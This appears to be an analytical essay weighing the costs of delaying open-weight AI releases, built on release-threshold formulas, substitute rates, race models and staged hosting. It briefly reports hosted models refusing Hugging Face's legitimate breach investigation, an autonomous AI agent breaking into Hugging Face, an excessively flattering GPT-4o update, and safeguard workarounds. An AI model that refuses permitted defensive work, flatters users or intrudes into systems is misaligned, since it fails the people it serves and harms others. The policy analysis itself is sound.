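The debate over Kimi K3 produced two public statements about these losses. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies it suspected of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). On July 24 Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Palantir. Google and OpenAI signed within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

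The signatories argue that open weights let small firms, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without paying top prices for every task. Competition between developers then lowers costs, and customers who hold the weights can keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also believe that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. They accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to demonstrated harms, so their position concerns the burden of proof as well as the evidence.

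Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with much of the letter on access, competition and customer control. Instead of a ban, he wanted tighter control of chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

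Amodei disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines.

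Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Axios reported that the White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of protecting its business. Whether attackers or defenders gain more is an empirical question, though, and neither side offered a measurement. Amodei wants to answer it with tests before release. Such tests could show whether a model helps someone make a virus, but not how fast governments would produce and distribute a vaccine, which his argument also depends on.

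The answer may also differ by field. Defenders can sometimes fix a software flaw within hours of finding it, so delaying their access to a model could do real damage to software security even if Amodei is right about biology. Because the weights contain all of a model's abilities, a publisher can't easily release the software skills without the dangerous biology unless it kept that biology out of the training data.

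*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests proceeding without knowing the answer, by letting publication continue and leaving governments to restrict it once damage appears. Governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first small one, and misuse of open models would probably start small. The essay acknowledges the serious objection that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there may be no small attack before a large one.

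A ban after the first disaster stops later publications, but it can't recall the weights that made the disaster possible. This plan therefore works only if the models published by then can't cause a much worse disaster.

### What users and researchers go without

Nobody has measured B for a real model. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so it reasoned by analogy. It cites estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's output and that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national output worldwide in the long run. These figures cover whole movements over many years. They are little help in estimating what people lose if one model comes out six months late, because people can use older models in the meantime.

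Prices are more informative about a single model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared the cost of running one large set of tests on several models:

| Model | Cost of the full set of tests |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $640 |

Kimi K3 was much cheaper than the two leading American models. But GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and xAI's hosted Grok 4.5 each cost less than a third as much as Kimi K3. Both were also faster, though somewhat less capable. Moonshot was charging this price for Kimi K3 before it published the weights, so customers could get the saving without publication. Publication does add competition between hosts. Taboga notes that DeepSeek's R1, released with open weights in January 2025, could cost little more than the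 rent on the chips because no single vendor set the price.

A developer that withholds weights can therefore still provide much of the benefit by hosting the model. If hosting provides 80% of it, waiting to publish forgoes only 0.2 of benefit per period, and the threshold for publishing at once, instead of hosting first, falls to about 0.25%. This holds even if a harmful model does as much damage while hosted.

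The remaining 20% may matter a great deal to people with little money. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a project that turns mathematics from books into proofs a computer can check. Converting a single book takes months of sustained use of a model. The researchers paid $1,200 for six monthly subscriptions, which had usage limits. When they paid by use, one 13-hour run cost about $1,300, and a month at that rate would cost about $70,000. They then tried an open-weight DeepSeek model and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the opening of a textbook, and both produced substantial proofs that the checking software accepted.

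That trial suggests an open-weight model could do part of the work, although the researchers would have to pay for machines to run it. If they had to wait a year for the weights, they might finish their proofs a year later. That delay matters, but it belongs in B. It would become part of L if they ran out of funding and gave up.

### The Hugging Face breach

Weaker defence is more plausibly a permanent loss, since nobody can undo a break-in that a better tool would have stopped. One well-documented case supports the signatories' claim about defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Staff had to work out what it had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

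Hugging Face's staff first gave the log to hosted frontier models, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company.

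Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. It also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

The case shows that an open-weight model can help defenders when hosted ones refuse. A single case can't show how often this happens, or whether it happens more often than attacks that open models make possible. It also doesn't show that a delay would have done harm. GLM-5.2 had been public for only a month, but an older open model might have been good enough, and Hugging Face didn't report trying one. Providers could also solve this particular problem by giving vetted investigators a less restricted version of their hosted models.

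Hugging Face had the equipment and staff to run a large model, but many defenders don't. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which studies the economics of finding software flaws, points out that open weights replace fees with the costs of computing, engineering and checking. It recommends comparing options by the total cost of reaching a given quality. A cheap model may not save any money if it flags a lot of harmless code as flawed.

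### Dependence and concentrated power

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and considered the problem too minor to justify the recall. The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

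This episode shows that hosted models can be recalled quickly. It also shows the risk to customers when someone else can withdraw a model they rely on, possibly for a bad reason. The order wouldn't have affected people running published weights. A board that counts recall as a benefit of hosting should therefore count mistaken recalls as a drawback. In this case the disruption was temporary, and Anthropic's other models kept working.

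The greater fear is that dependence becomes permanent. The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that users truly own an AI model only if they have its weights, and that if AI becomes central to the economy, such ownership could decide whether people are independent or at the mercy of a few companies. Amodei worries more that authoritarian governments might use AI to gain permanent military superiority, and he thinks this danger is the same whether or not they publish their models. In both cases, power could be as hard to take back as published weights, much as Kolstad argued that spending on preventing pollution can be as irreversible as the pollution itself. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) allows for one-off losses from political capture under controlled access, but sets them to zero in its main calculation.

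Concentrated power could make L very large, but nobody knows how to estimate it. Suppose one period of delay adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a permanent concentration of power. For L to be 5, that outcome would have to be 5,000 times as bad as going without a benign model for one period. Someone might reasonably accept this figure, since a whole political order is at stake. But a board that counts one-in-a-thousand disasters from waiting also has to count those from publishing. If publishing adds an equal chance of an equally bad pandemic, which waiting would prevent, that risk cancels the whole term.

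A few months' delay to one model also seems unlikely to entrench anyone's power while other open models are available. A permanent rule that kept every advanced model closed might do so, so the argument about power is much stronger against such a rule than against a single hold with an end date.

### How drug regulators could price delay

Drug regulators face a similar choice. They can approve a drug that doesn't work and has side effects, or reject one that works. The usual standard limits the first mistake by allowing a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) tried to calculate which limit would do the least total harm from both mistakes for each disease. The two middle figures in the table come from an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), which also explains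 the method.

They used American data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm from both mistakes. They then assigned a starting probability that the drug works, and looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm, including harm to patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial.

| Disease | Best limit on passing a useless drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23.9–27.8% |
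| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2–1.5% |

The best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug is about ten times the usual one for pancreatic cancer, because a dying patient with no other treatment loses more by missing an effective drug than by trying a useless one. The usual limit is too lax for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

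These percentages are the chance that a trial passes a useless drug, whereas the release threshold is the probability that a particular model is harmful. To compare them, suppose half of all candidate drugs work and trials pass 80% of those. About 3% of approved drugs are then useless with a 2.5% limit, and about 26% with a 27.8% limit.

The comparison supports lowering the standard of proof as delay does more harm, but it gives little support for a lax standard for open weights. Most people waiting for an open-weight model can use another model, while the patients in the extreme case have no alternative. Regulators can also take a bad drug off the market, whereas released weights cannot be recalled. And patients who try a risky drug accept most of the risk themselves, but the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model never agreed to its release. On these points a typical model release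 is closer to the case of prostate cancer, for which the calculation supports more caution than usual.

### Bostrom on the price of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered delay with far higher stakes. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the galaxies around our own. Even on the paper's most cautious figures, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed.

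Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than speed to anyone who wants as many good lives as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He added that people who care only about those already alive should put more weight on speed, since anyone who dies during the delay gets none of the benefits.

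Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the consequences of that second view. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans, and he compares launching it to a risky operation for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day without it. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left, and superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

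(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If the danger falls over time, people can do better by waiting. Let p₀ be the initial risk of catastrophe and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. The best delay is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

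or zero if this is negative. With an initial risk of 20% and the life expectancies above, the formula gives these delays:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 99% | 9 months |

A long wait achieves little if safety work is very slow, or so fast that it is soon done. Bostrom also expects the fastest progress just after a system exists, when researchers can study it directly, so he favours rapid development followed by a short pause before deployment. When he adds safety tests to his model, the best plan is to launch if the results are good and keep working if they are bad, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. A board deciding whether to release a finished AI model would be at the stage where he thinks a pause does the most good.

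Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do lasting damage. A temporary ban might become permanent, or governments might build an oppressive system to enforce it. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military and concentrate power there. All of these harms would count towards L. Bostrom considers them plausible but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these risks for a chance to live to 1,000, and he thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges that he omits future generations and leaves their interests to later work.

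That omission changes the result. On the 2026 figures, reducing the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years (1% of 1,400) to the average person's expected life. When the risk is low, a year's delay subtracts about 34 years, because one person in 40 dies before the launch. Reducing the risk by one percentage point therefore justifies about five months of delay, compared with more than 10 million years on the 2003 argument.

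Five months is still much longer than the two weeks that Z.ai spent on extra evaluation. Even counting only people alive today, a two-week delay to superintelligence is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. Holding back one model's weights for that long would almost certainly delay superintelligence by much less than two weeks.

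## Is waiting worth anything if someone else will release?

A developer that learns its model is harmful can keep it private, but it can't stop another company from publishing an equally dangerous one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause when its safety measures lagged behind its models' abilities. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept advancing. Developers can make the same argument for publishing weights. Its strength depends on how soon a rival would publish and on who could do harm in the meantime.

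### Adding a rival to the release example

A substitute is another model, from any source, that gives someone a comparable capability. Let s be the chance that an equivalent, open-weight substitute appears by the end of the wait. If one does, the world gets the same benefits and harms from the second period on, whatever the developer decides. What the developer learns by waiting is therefore useful only if none appears, which has probability 1 − s.

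As before, q is the chance that waiting exposes a harmful model, and D is today's value of one unit in every later period, which is 9. Publishing now is better than waiting only if

(1 − p)B − pH > (1 − s)qpHD

which gives a release threshold of

p* = B/(B + H(1 + (1 − s)qD))

With B = 1, H = 9 and q = 1, the threshold is 1.1% if no substitute can appear. It rises to 2.0% when s is 0.5, to 5.5% when s is 0.9, and to 10% when a substitute is certain. The threshold for a hosted model is also 10%, so a certain substitute removes all the extra caution that irreversibility would otherwise justify. The 10% threshold still applies, so a developer that puts the probability of harm at 15% should hold back. The substitute doesn't exist yet, and publishing now would add a period of expected harm that outweighs the benefit.

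"Someone else will do it" is a good reason to publish only if it is very likely to be true. At an 8% probability of harm, a chance s that someone else will release reduces the gain from waiting from 6.48q to 6.48(1 − s)q, while the loss from waiting stays at 0.20. If waiting would certainly expose a harmful model (q = 1), the developer should wait unless s is above 97%. If waiting has only a 20% chance of exposing one (q = 0.2), that threshold falls to 85%.

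The formula favours waiting in one respect, because it assumes that a substitute arrives during the wait or never. If every later period instead brings the same chance of a substitute, the developer is responsible for the harm from its own release only until one arrives. The term (1 − s)D then becomes δ(1 − s)/(1 − δ(1 − s)).

| Chance of a substitute (s) | Threshold if it appears during the wait or never | Threshold if the chance recurs every period |
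|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

For AI, it seems more realistic to assume that someone else could release a substitute in any period, because new models keep coming. This considerably weakens the case for waiting, but a developer facing a 50% chance of a substitute in each period would still need to be 94% confident that its model is benign before releasing it.

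### What one release adds

Sometimes the substitute already exists. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open model by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the risk of misuse from closed models and older technologies such as web search. If a model in circulation can do everything the new one can, publishing the new one adds no harm.

A board has to subtract the benefit that existing models already provide, as well as the harm they already cause. Suppose they already cause 80% of the harm that the new model would cause but provide only half of its benefit. The 10% threshold then rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 1.8), or 22%. If they cause half of the harm and provide 80% of the benefit, it falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 4.5), or 4%. A developer that mentions rival models only when discussing harm makes its release look better than it is.

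Marginal risk also changes quickly. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and cyberattacks, and found that most studies hadn't clearly measured how much risk open models added. They judged the added risk low in some cases, such as using a model to find software flaws automatically, but expected this to change as models improved. By September 2026 Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to attackers.

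The main objection to this approach is that small increments add up. A board might approve any model that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by less than one percentage point over the models already public. Ten releases that each add 0.9 points would all pass, and together they would raise the chance by nine points. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so two companies that publish in turn can each cite the other's last model to show that their own adds little.

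A regulator could fix this by measuring every release against the same starting date and limiting the total increase, but that would create a dispute over who gets to use up the allowance. A single developer can't fix it, because it controls only the increase from its own releases. If it refuses to publish the tenth model, the first nine are still in circulation.

### Whom does withholding delay?

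A single value of s treats everyone as equally able to find a substitute. A government agency may be able to steal a model's weights or train a similar model on its outputs, while a small hospital or a teenage hacker has to wait until someone publishes one. Commey builds a mathematical model of release around this difference, with three kinds of actor:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can pursue substitutes even if the developer restricts its model.
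- Opportunistic adversaries mostly can't, but they become more numerous when access is easy.
- Distributed defenders are the many separate organisations and software maintainers who could use the model for protection.

In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each get an adequate substitute at a random time. The acquisition rate, λ, is the chance per year of getting one by any route, including theft, independent development and foreign releases, and the average wait is 1/λ years. The starting values of λ are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years.

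Proposition 1 measures how much access each group has while the developer restricts the model. If ρ is the yearly discount rate, the discounted time that a group spends with a substitute is

A = λ/[ρ(λ + ρ)]

This rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. With Commey's ρ of 0.35, restriction reduces adversaries' discounted access by 27% and defenders' by 33%, compared with immediate release.

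Proposition 2 describes what release adds for each group by a given date. If u is how useful the model is to a group, release adds an expected capability at time t of

u × e^(−λt)

The second factor is the chance that the group would still lack a substitute. After one year this is 39% for sophisticated adversaries and 50% for defenders, so defenders gain more from release if the model is equally useful to both. For opportunistic attackers the rate λ may be close to zero, and release would then add almost the full capability. Commey also shows that adversaries can gain more than defenders if the model is more useful to them. If λ is 2 for adversaries and 0.5 for defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries, adversaries gain 0.68 from release and defenders 0.61.

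Proposition 3 gives the speed of substitution at which release becomes better than control. It starts from the case where sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute. Let θ be the amount by which release is worse than control in that case, as a share of the harm those adversaries would do if they had the model from the start. In a simplified version of the model where harm is proportional to capability, release is better once the adversaries' rate exceeds

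λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

With ρ at 0.35 and θ at 0.6, λ* is 0.525, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute within 1.9 years on average. If θ is 0.9, that average must be within about four months. If θ is 1 or more, because opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe, release is worse however fast adversaries find substitutes. This agrees with the release example, in which the bar is still 10% even when a substitute is certain.

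These results also show that s should be an average across everyone who might misuse the model, weighted by how much harm each would do. At Commey's rate, sophisticated adversaries have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year. If they would do half the harm and opportunists with no other route would do the rest, s is about 31%. With q at 1, that raises the threshold only from 1.1% to 1.5%.

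### Which policy comes out best?

Commey's full calculation compares four policies: keeping access controlled, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing, publishing at once with default safeguards, and publishing with minimal restrictions. Each policy brings benefits and misuse every year. Publication also carries a one-off irreversibility cost for lasting losses that the yearly figures leave out. Commey sets it at 0.38 with safeguards and 0.52 with minimal restrictions. At a 35% discount rate, 0.38 is equivalent to a loss of about 0.13 every year, compared with a yearly loss of about 0.24 from opportunistic misuse of the safeguarded model.

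Commey's model treats irreversibility differently from the release example. The developer chooses a policy at the start and learns nothing that could change it, so the model contains no quasi-option value. Commey assumes the irreversibility cost, whereas the premium in the release example follows from the chance to learn. The 35% discount rate also favours publication, because harm ten years away counts for only 3% of the same harm today.

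With the starting values, a head start for defenders is slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs and repeated this with a wider range for each input. The table shows how often each policy was best.

| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then publication | 31.3% | 23.7% |
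| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations. Widening the ranges therefore quadruples its share without any new evidence about AI. Commey warns that the shares aren't probabilities and that the inputs are illustrative assumptions. For example, nobody has measured how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute, or how many attackers act only because a model is public.

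The calculation is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. The share for controlled access is 25.3% in the slowest quarter of adversary substitution rates and 12.9% in the fastest. It is 2.5% in the lowest quarter of opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. In Commey's model, the number of amateurs who can't get the capability any other way matters more than whether China or another state will get it anyway, though the debate over open weights often concentrates on the latter.

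### How long before an open model catches up?

The closest measure of s we have is the time open models take to match closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short security tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

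AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had only a few of them and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also didn't try hard to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Later figures don't show a steady narrowing. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October that GLM-5.3's cyber scores matched those of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. The lag in general ability is shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general scores on December 3. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on November 4. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

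The estimated lag depends partly on the test. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in overall ability, but on AISI's short security tasks it was five months behind. A lag in test scores can also overstate how long one dangerous ability takes to spread. If we count Barry's lag back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched closed models from about February, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Yet Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 shared Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users received the fixes.

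These lags are most relevant to a company considering whether to publish a leading closed model. An open model will probably have caught up if the company waits six months, but probably not if it waits two weeks. The company that leads among open models has less time, because its nearest rival may be only weeks behind. Kimi K3's weights came out 41 days after those of GLM-5.2, the model it overtook. But Kimi K3.1 Pro still led 29 days after its release, so a substitute doesn't always arrive within a month.

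Short holds can still be worthwhile. In the earlier case of a two-week hold at an 8% probability of harm, if no substitute will ever appear, the hold is worthwhile even if the tests have only a 0.1% chance of detecting a harmful model. If substitutes arrive at a steady rate, the required chance rises to about 2.5% when they take 5.5 months on average, and to about 20% when they take one month. These figures also count the harm that the developer avoids during the two weeks. The case for a hold therefore depends much more on the quality of the tests for Moonshot or Z.ai than for a company that is months ahead.

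### One mistaken release is enough

The likelihood of a rival release can also be a reason for more caution. Suppose ten developers have similar models, the models are harmful, and each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Each developer would have to cut its chance of a mistake to about 0.5% to bring the joint risk back down to 5%.

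This can happen even if no developer is reckless. Suppose the true probability of harm is 8%, and each board's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4% and 12%. If each board publishes when its estimate is below 5.5%, it has a 19% chance of publishing wrongly. Among ten boards with independent estimates, there is an 87% chance that at least one will publish wrongly because its estimate happened to be too low, even though all ten followed the same rule.

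Bostrom and his co-authors suggested that people in this position give weight to the rest of the group's judgement. If nine developers with similar models have all declined to publish, the tenth should suspect that it has missed something. The others' refusal is weaker evidence if they withheld their models to protect their sales. If the developers all relied on the same flawed test, their mistakes would not be independent. The chance of a wrong release would then be closer to 5% than to 40%, but the agreement of the other nine would be little extra evidence.

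A developer that expects a rival to make a mistake has less to gain by waiting, so the curse doesn't refute the argument from substitution. But with these figures the effect is small. There is a 37% chance that at least one of the nine other developers publishes, which raises the tenth developer's threshold from 1.1% to 1.6%, still far too low to justify publishing at 8%.

A veto creates the opposite problem. If ten reviewers must all approve a release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a benign model, they will block 40% of benign models. A majority vote avoids both problems if the reviewers' mistakes are mostly independent.

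### How rivals talk themselves into publishing

Expectations about rivals can be self-fulfilling. Suppose two developers care only about the public good and have equivalent models with an 8% chance of being harmful. The effects of release last indefinitely, and waiting one period reveals whether the models are harmful. The table shows the value to society of one developer's choice.

| Developer's choice | Rival also waits for the truth | Rival publishes by the end of the wait |
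|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | 8.28 | 1.8 |

Each developer should wait if it expects the other to wait, and publish if it is sure the other will publish. If both are sure of this, both publish and both predictions come true. A developer that waits while its rival publishes loses only 0.2, but one that publishes when its rival would have waited loses 6.28. These developers have no conflict of interest, so a reliable way to check each other's plans would solve the problem.

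Commercial rivals do have conflicting interests. In Qi's model, two firms are developing AI systems that become better and safer with time. The firm that releases first gets a share α of the market, which is more than half. If both release together, they split it equally. When both expect to release on the same date, either can gain by releasing slightly earlier, so they keep undercutting each other until going first is worth no more than letting the rival go first and releasing a better product later.

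Qi gives an example in which α is 70% and time is in arbitrary units. A firm with no rival would release at 2.40, and the best date for society is 2.64. Two competing firms would release at 0.38, when their systems have reached 32% of their full quality instead of 93%. Most of the gap comes from competition, because a firm with no rival would wait almost long enough even if it ignored harm to others.

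The race gets worse as more firms join. Qi also finds that a slower firm may publish its weights to reduce the leader's market power, which makes the leader hurry to earn what it can first. The release of four leading models in November 2025, which Qi cites as evidence, only weakly supports the theory because companies that use similar chips and methods might finish at similar times anyway.

Firms also don't pay for most of the harm they cause. If a developer bears only a tenth of it, H in the formula falls from 9 to 0.9. With s at zero and q at 1, the developer's threshold is then 10%, while society's is 1.1%. A company that profits from controlled access may also withhold a model whose publication would benefit society.

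### What joint rules could recover

Rivalry reduces what each firm can achieve by waiting, but not what all of them could achieve by waiting together. Suppose the probability of harm is 3%, and each firm thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival will publish. The probability of harm is below each firm's threshold of 5.5%, so each publishes even if it cares only about the public good. Publishing is worth 7 to society, but a rule that made every firm wait to learn whether the model is harmful would be worth 8.73.

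Such a rule works only if it covers the firms that would otherwise publish. In Raschka's comparison, a Chinese model led and the best American open model was about three months behind, so a rule binding only American companies would not cover the strongest open model. Commey points out that American chip controls may slow the training of future substitutes but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

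An agreement to wait could work even if it covered only some of the leading developers. At a 3% probability of harm, waiting is better for each firm as soon as the chance of a rival release falls below 71%, and a partial agreement could lower it that far. Firms outside the agreement might then have less reason to hurry.

Qi finds that a minimum quality standard can produce the best outcome, because no firm can gain by releasing before it meets the standard, but that a compulsory waiting period can make things worse. If firms must freeze their systems when they announce them, and the first to announce gets the larger market share, they will announce earlier and release worse systems. In Qi's example, a waiting period of 0.19 would leave the release date unchanged but cut quality from 32% to 17%.

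That result depends on the freeze. A delay helps if firms can keep improving their systems during it. Qi's main model also has no uncertainty about harm, so nobody learns anything from the delay, whereas in the release example learning is the only reason to wait. A rule consistent with both findings could require specific evidence before publication and let developers fix the faults that the tests reveal.

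According to Qi, voluntary promises can also slow a race if rivals can detect and punish violations. Everyone can easily see when a company publishes weights. But a penalty can't bring the weights back, so the threat of one has to deter the first violation.

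## Can staged release buy information without giving up control?

A developer can host a model without publishing its weights, watch what happens and decide about the weights later. In the release example, at an 8% probability of harm, hosting for one period and then deciding was worth 1.028, compared with 0.828 for holding the model back and 0.38 for publishing at once. That calculation assumed the developer would learn the truth whether it hosted the model or held it back. In reality, it learns different things in each case.

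### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish two ways of finding out whether a technology is dangerous. Learning by waiting happens over time, even if use of the technology doesn't increase. While a developer holds a model back, testers can write better tests, and other companies' models may show what a similar ability does in the world. Learning by use happens because people use the technology. Customers give a model tasks that no tester thought of, and they use it much more than testers do, so rare faults are more likely to appear.

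A side effect may become visible only after many people have used a technology for a long time. Discovering such an effect requires both waiting, which delays the benefits, and use, which risks the harm.

People learn a great deal from using a model after its weights are published, but too late for the developer to act on most of it. If the developer hosts the model instead, people can learn some of the same things while the developer can still recall it. For example, evaluators discovered that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was excessively flattering only after OpenAI had released it, but OpenAI could still go back to the old version.

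### What a hosted stage leaves out

Customers of a hosted model use it with its safeguards on, so their behaviour shows little about what people will do once they can remove those safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe narrowing this gap by letting customers fine-tune the hosted model before the developer publishes it. A company that plans to keep its model closed has to block harmful training data, which leads attackers to disguise the data. A company preparing to publish would rather let the data through and see what people do with it, so attackers have little reason to hide what they are doing.

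That seems optimistic about attackers. Someone with a criminal plan might still avoid a service that keeps records, especially if the developer has already announced when it will release the weights. The most dangerous users can then wait for a copy that nobody monitors. Outsiders with the weights can also change the model in ways other than fine-tuning, such as cutting parts out, merging it with another model or altering its internal calculations as it runs.

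This limits how much evidence hosting can provide. Suppose half of harmful models do harm only after someone modifies their weights. Even if a hosted stage exposed all the rest, a clean result would only double the odds that the model is benign. A developer that was 92% confident the model was benign (odds of 11.5 to 1) would become about 96% confident (23 to 1). To become much more confident than that, it would need to test deliberately modified versions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

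Casper and colleagues also consider arrangements between hosting and publication, but none is practical yet. A developer could give users most of the model and keep some layers on its own servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and nobody knows how large the part must be to stay secret. The developer could lock the model to particular hardware, but many users wouldn't have it. Or it could encrypt the model so that it runs only on approved inputs, but existing methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has at least 28,000 times as many.

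### Gradual adoption when time does the teaching

Economists have mostly studied technologies that spread gradually. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, each sector that has adopted it has some chance of being unable to switch back. Their example is schools that discover chatbots harm learning but can't get rid of them.

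Society learns only by waiting in this model. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however many sectors have switched. If a harmful technology would reveal itself at a rate of 0.2 a year, for example, an 8% probability of harm falls to about 3% after five quiet years. A sector should adopt the technology once

extra output now > P(harmful) × rate of disaster × P(stuck) × loss if stuck

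The probability of harm falls over time, so the least dangerous sectors should adopt the technology first and the others later. Under reasonable conditions, adoption starts slowly and speeds up only when society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-improving technology should usually spread more slowly, because more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

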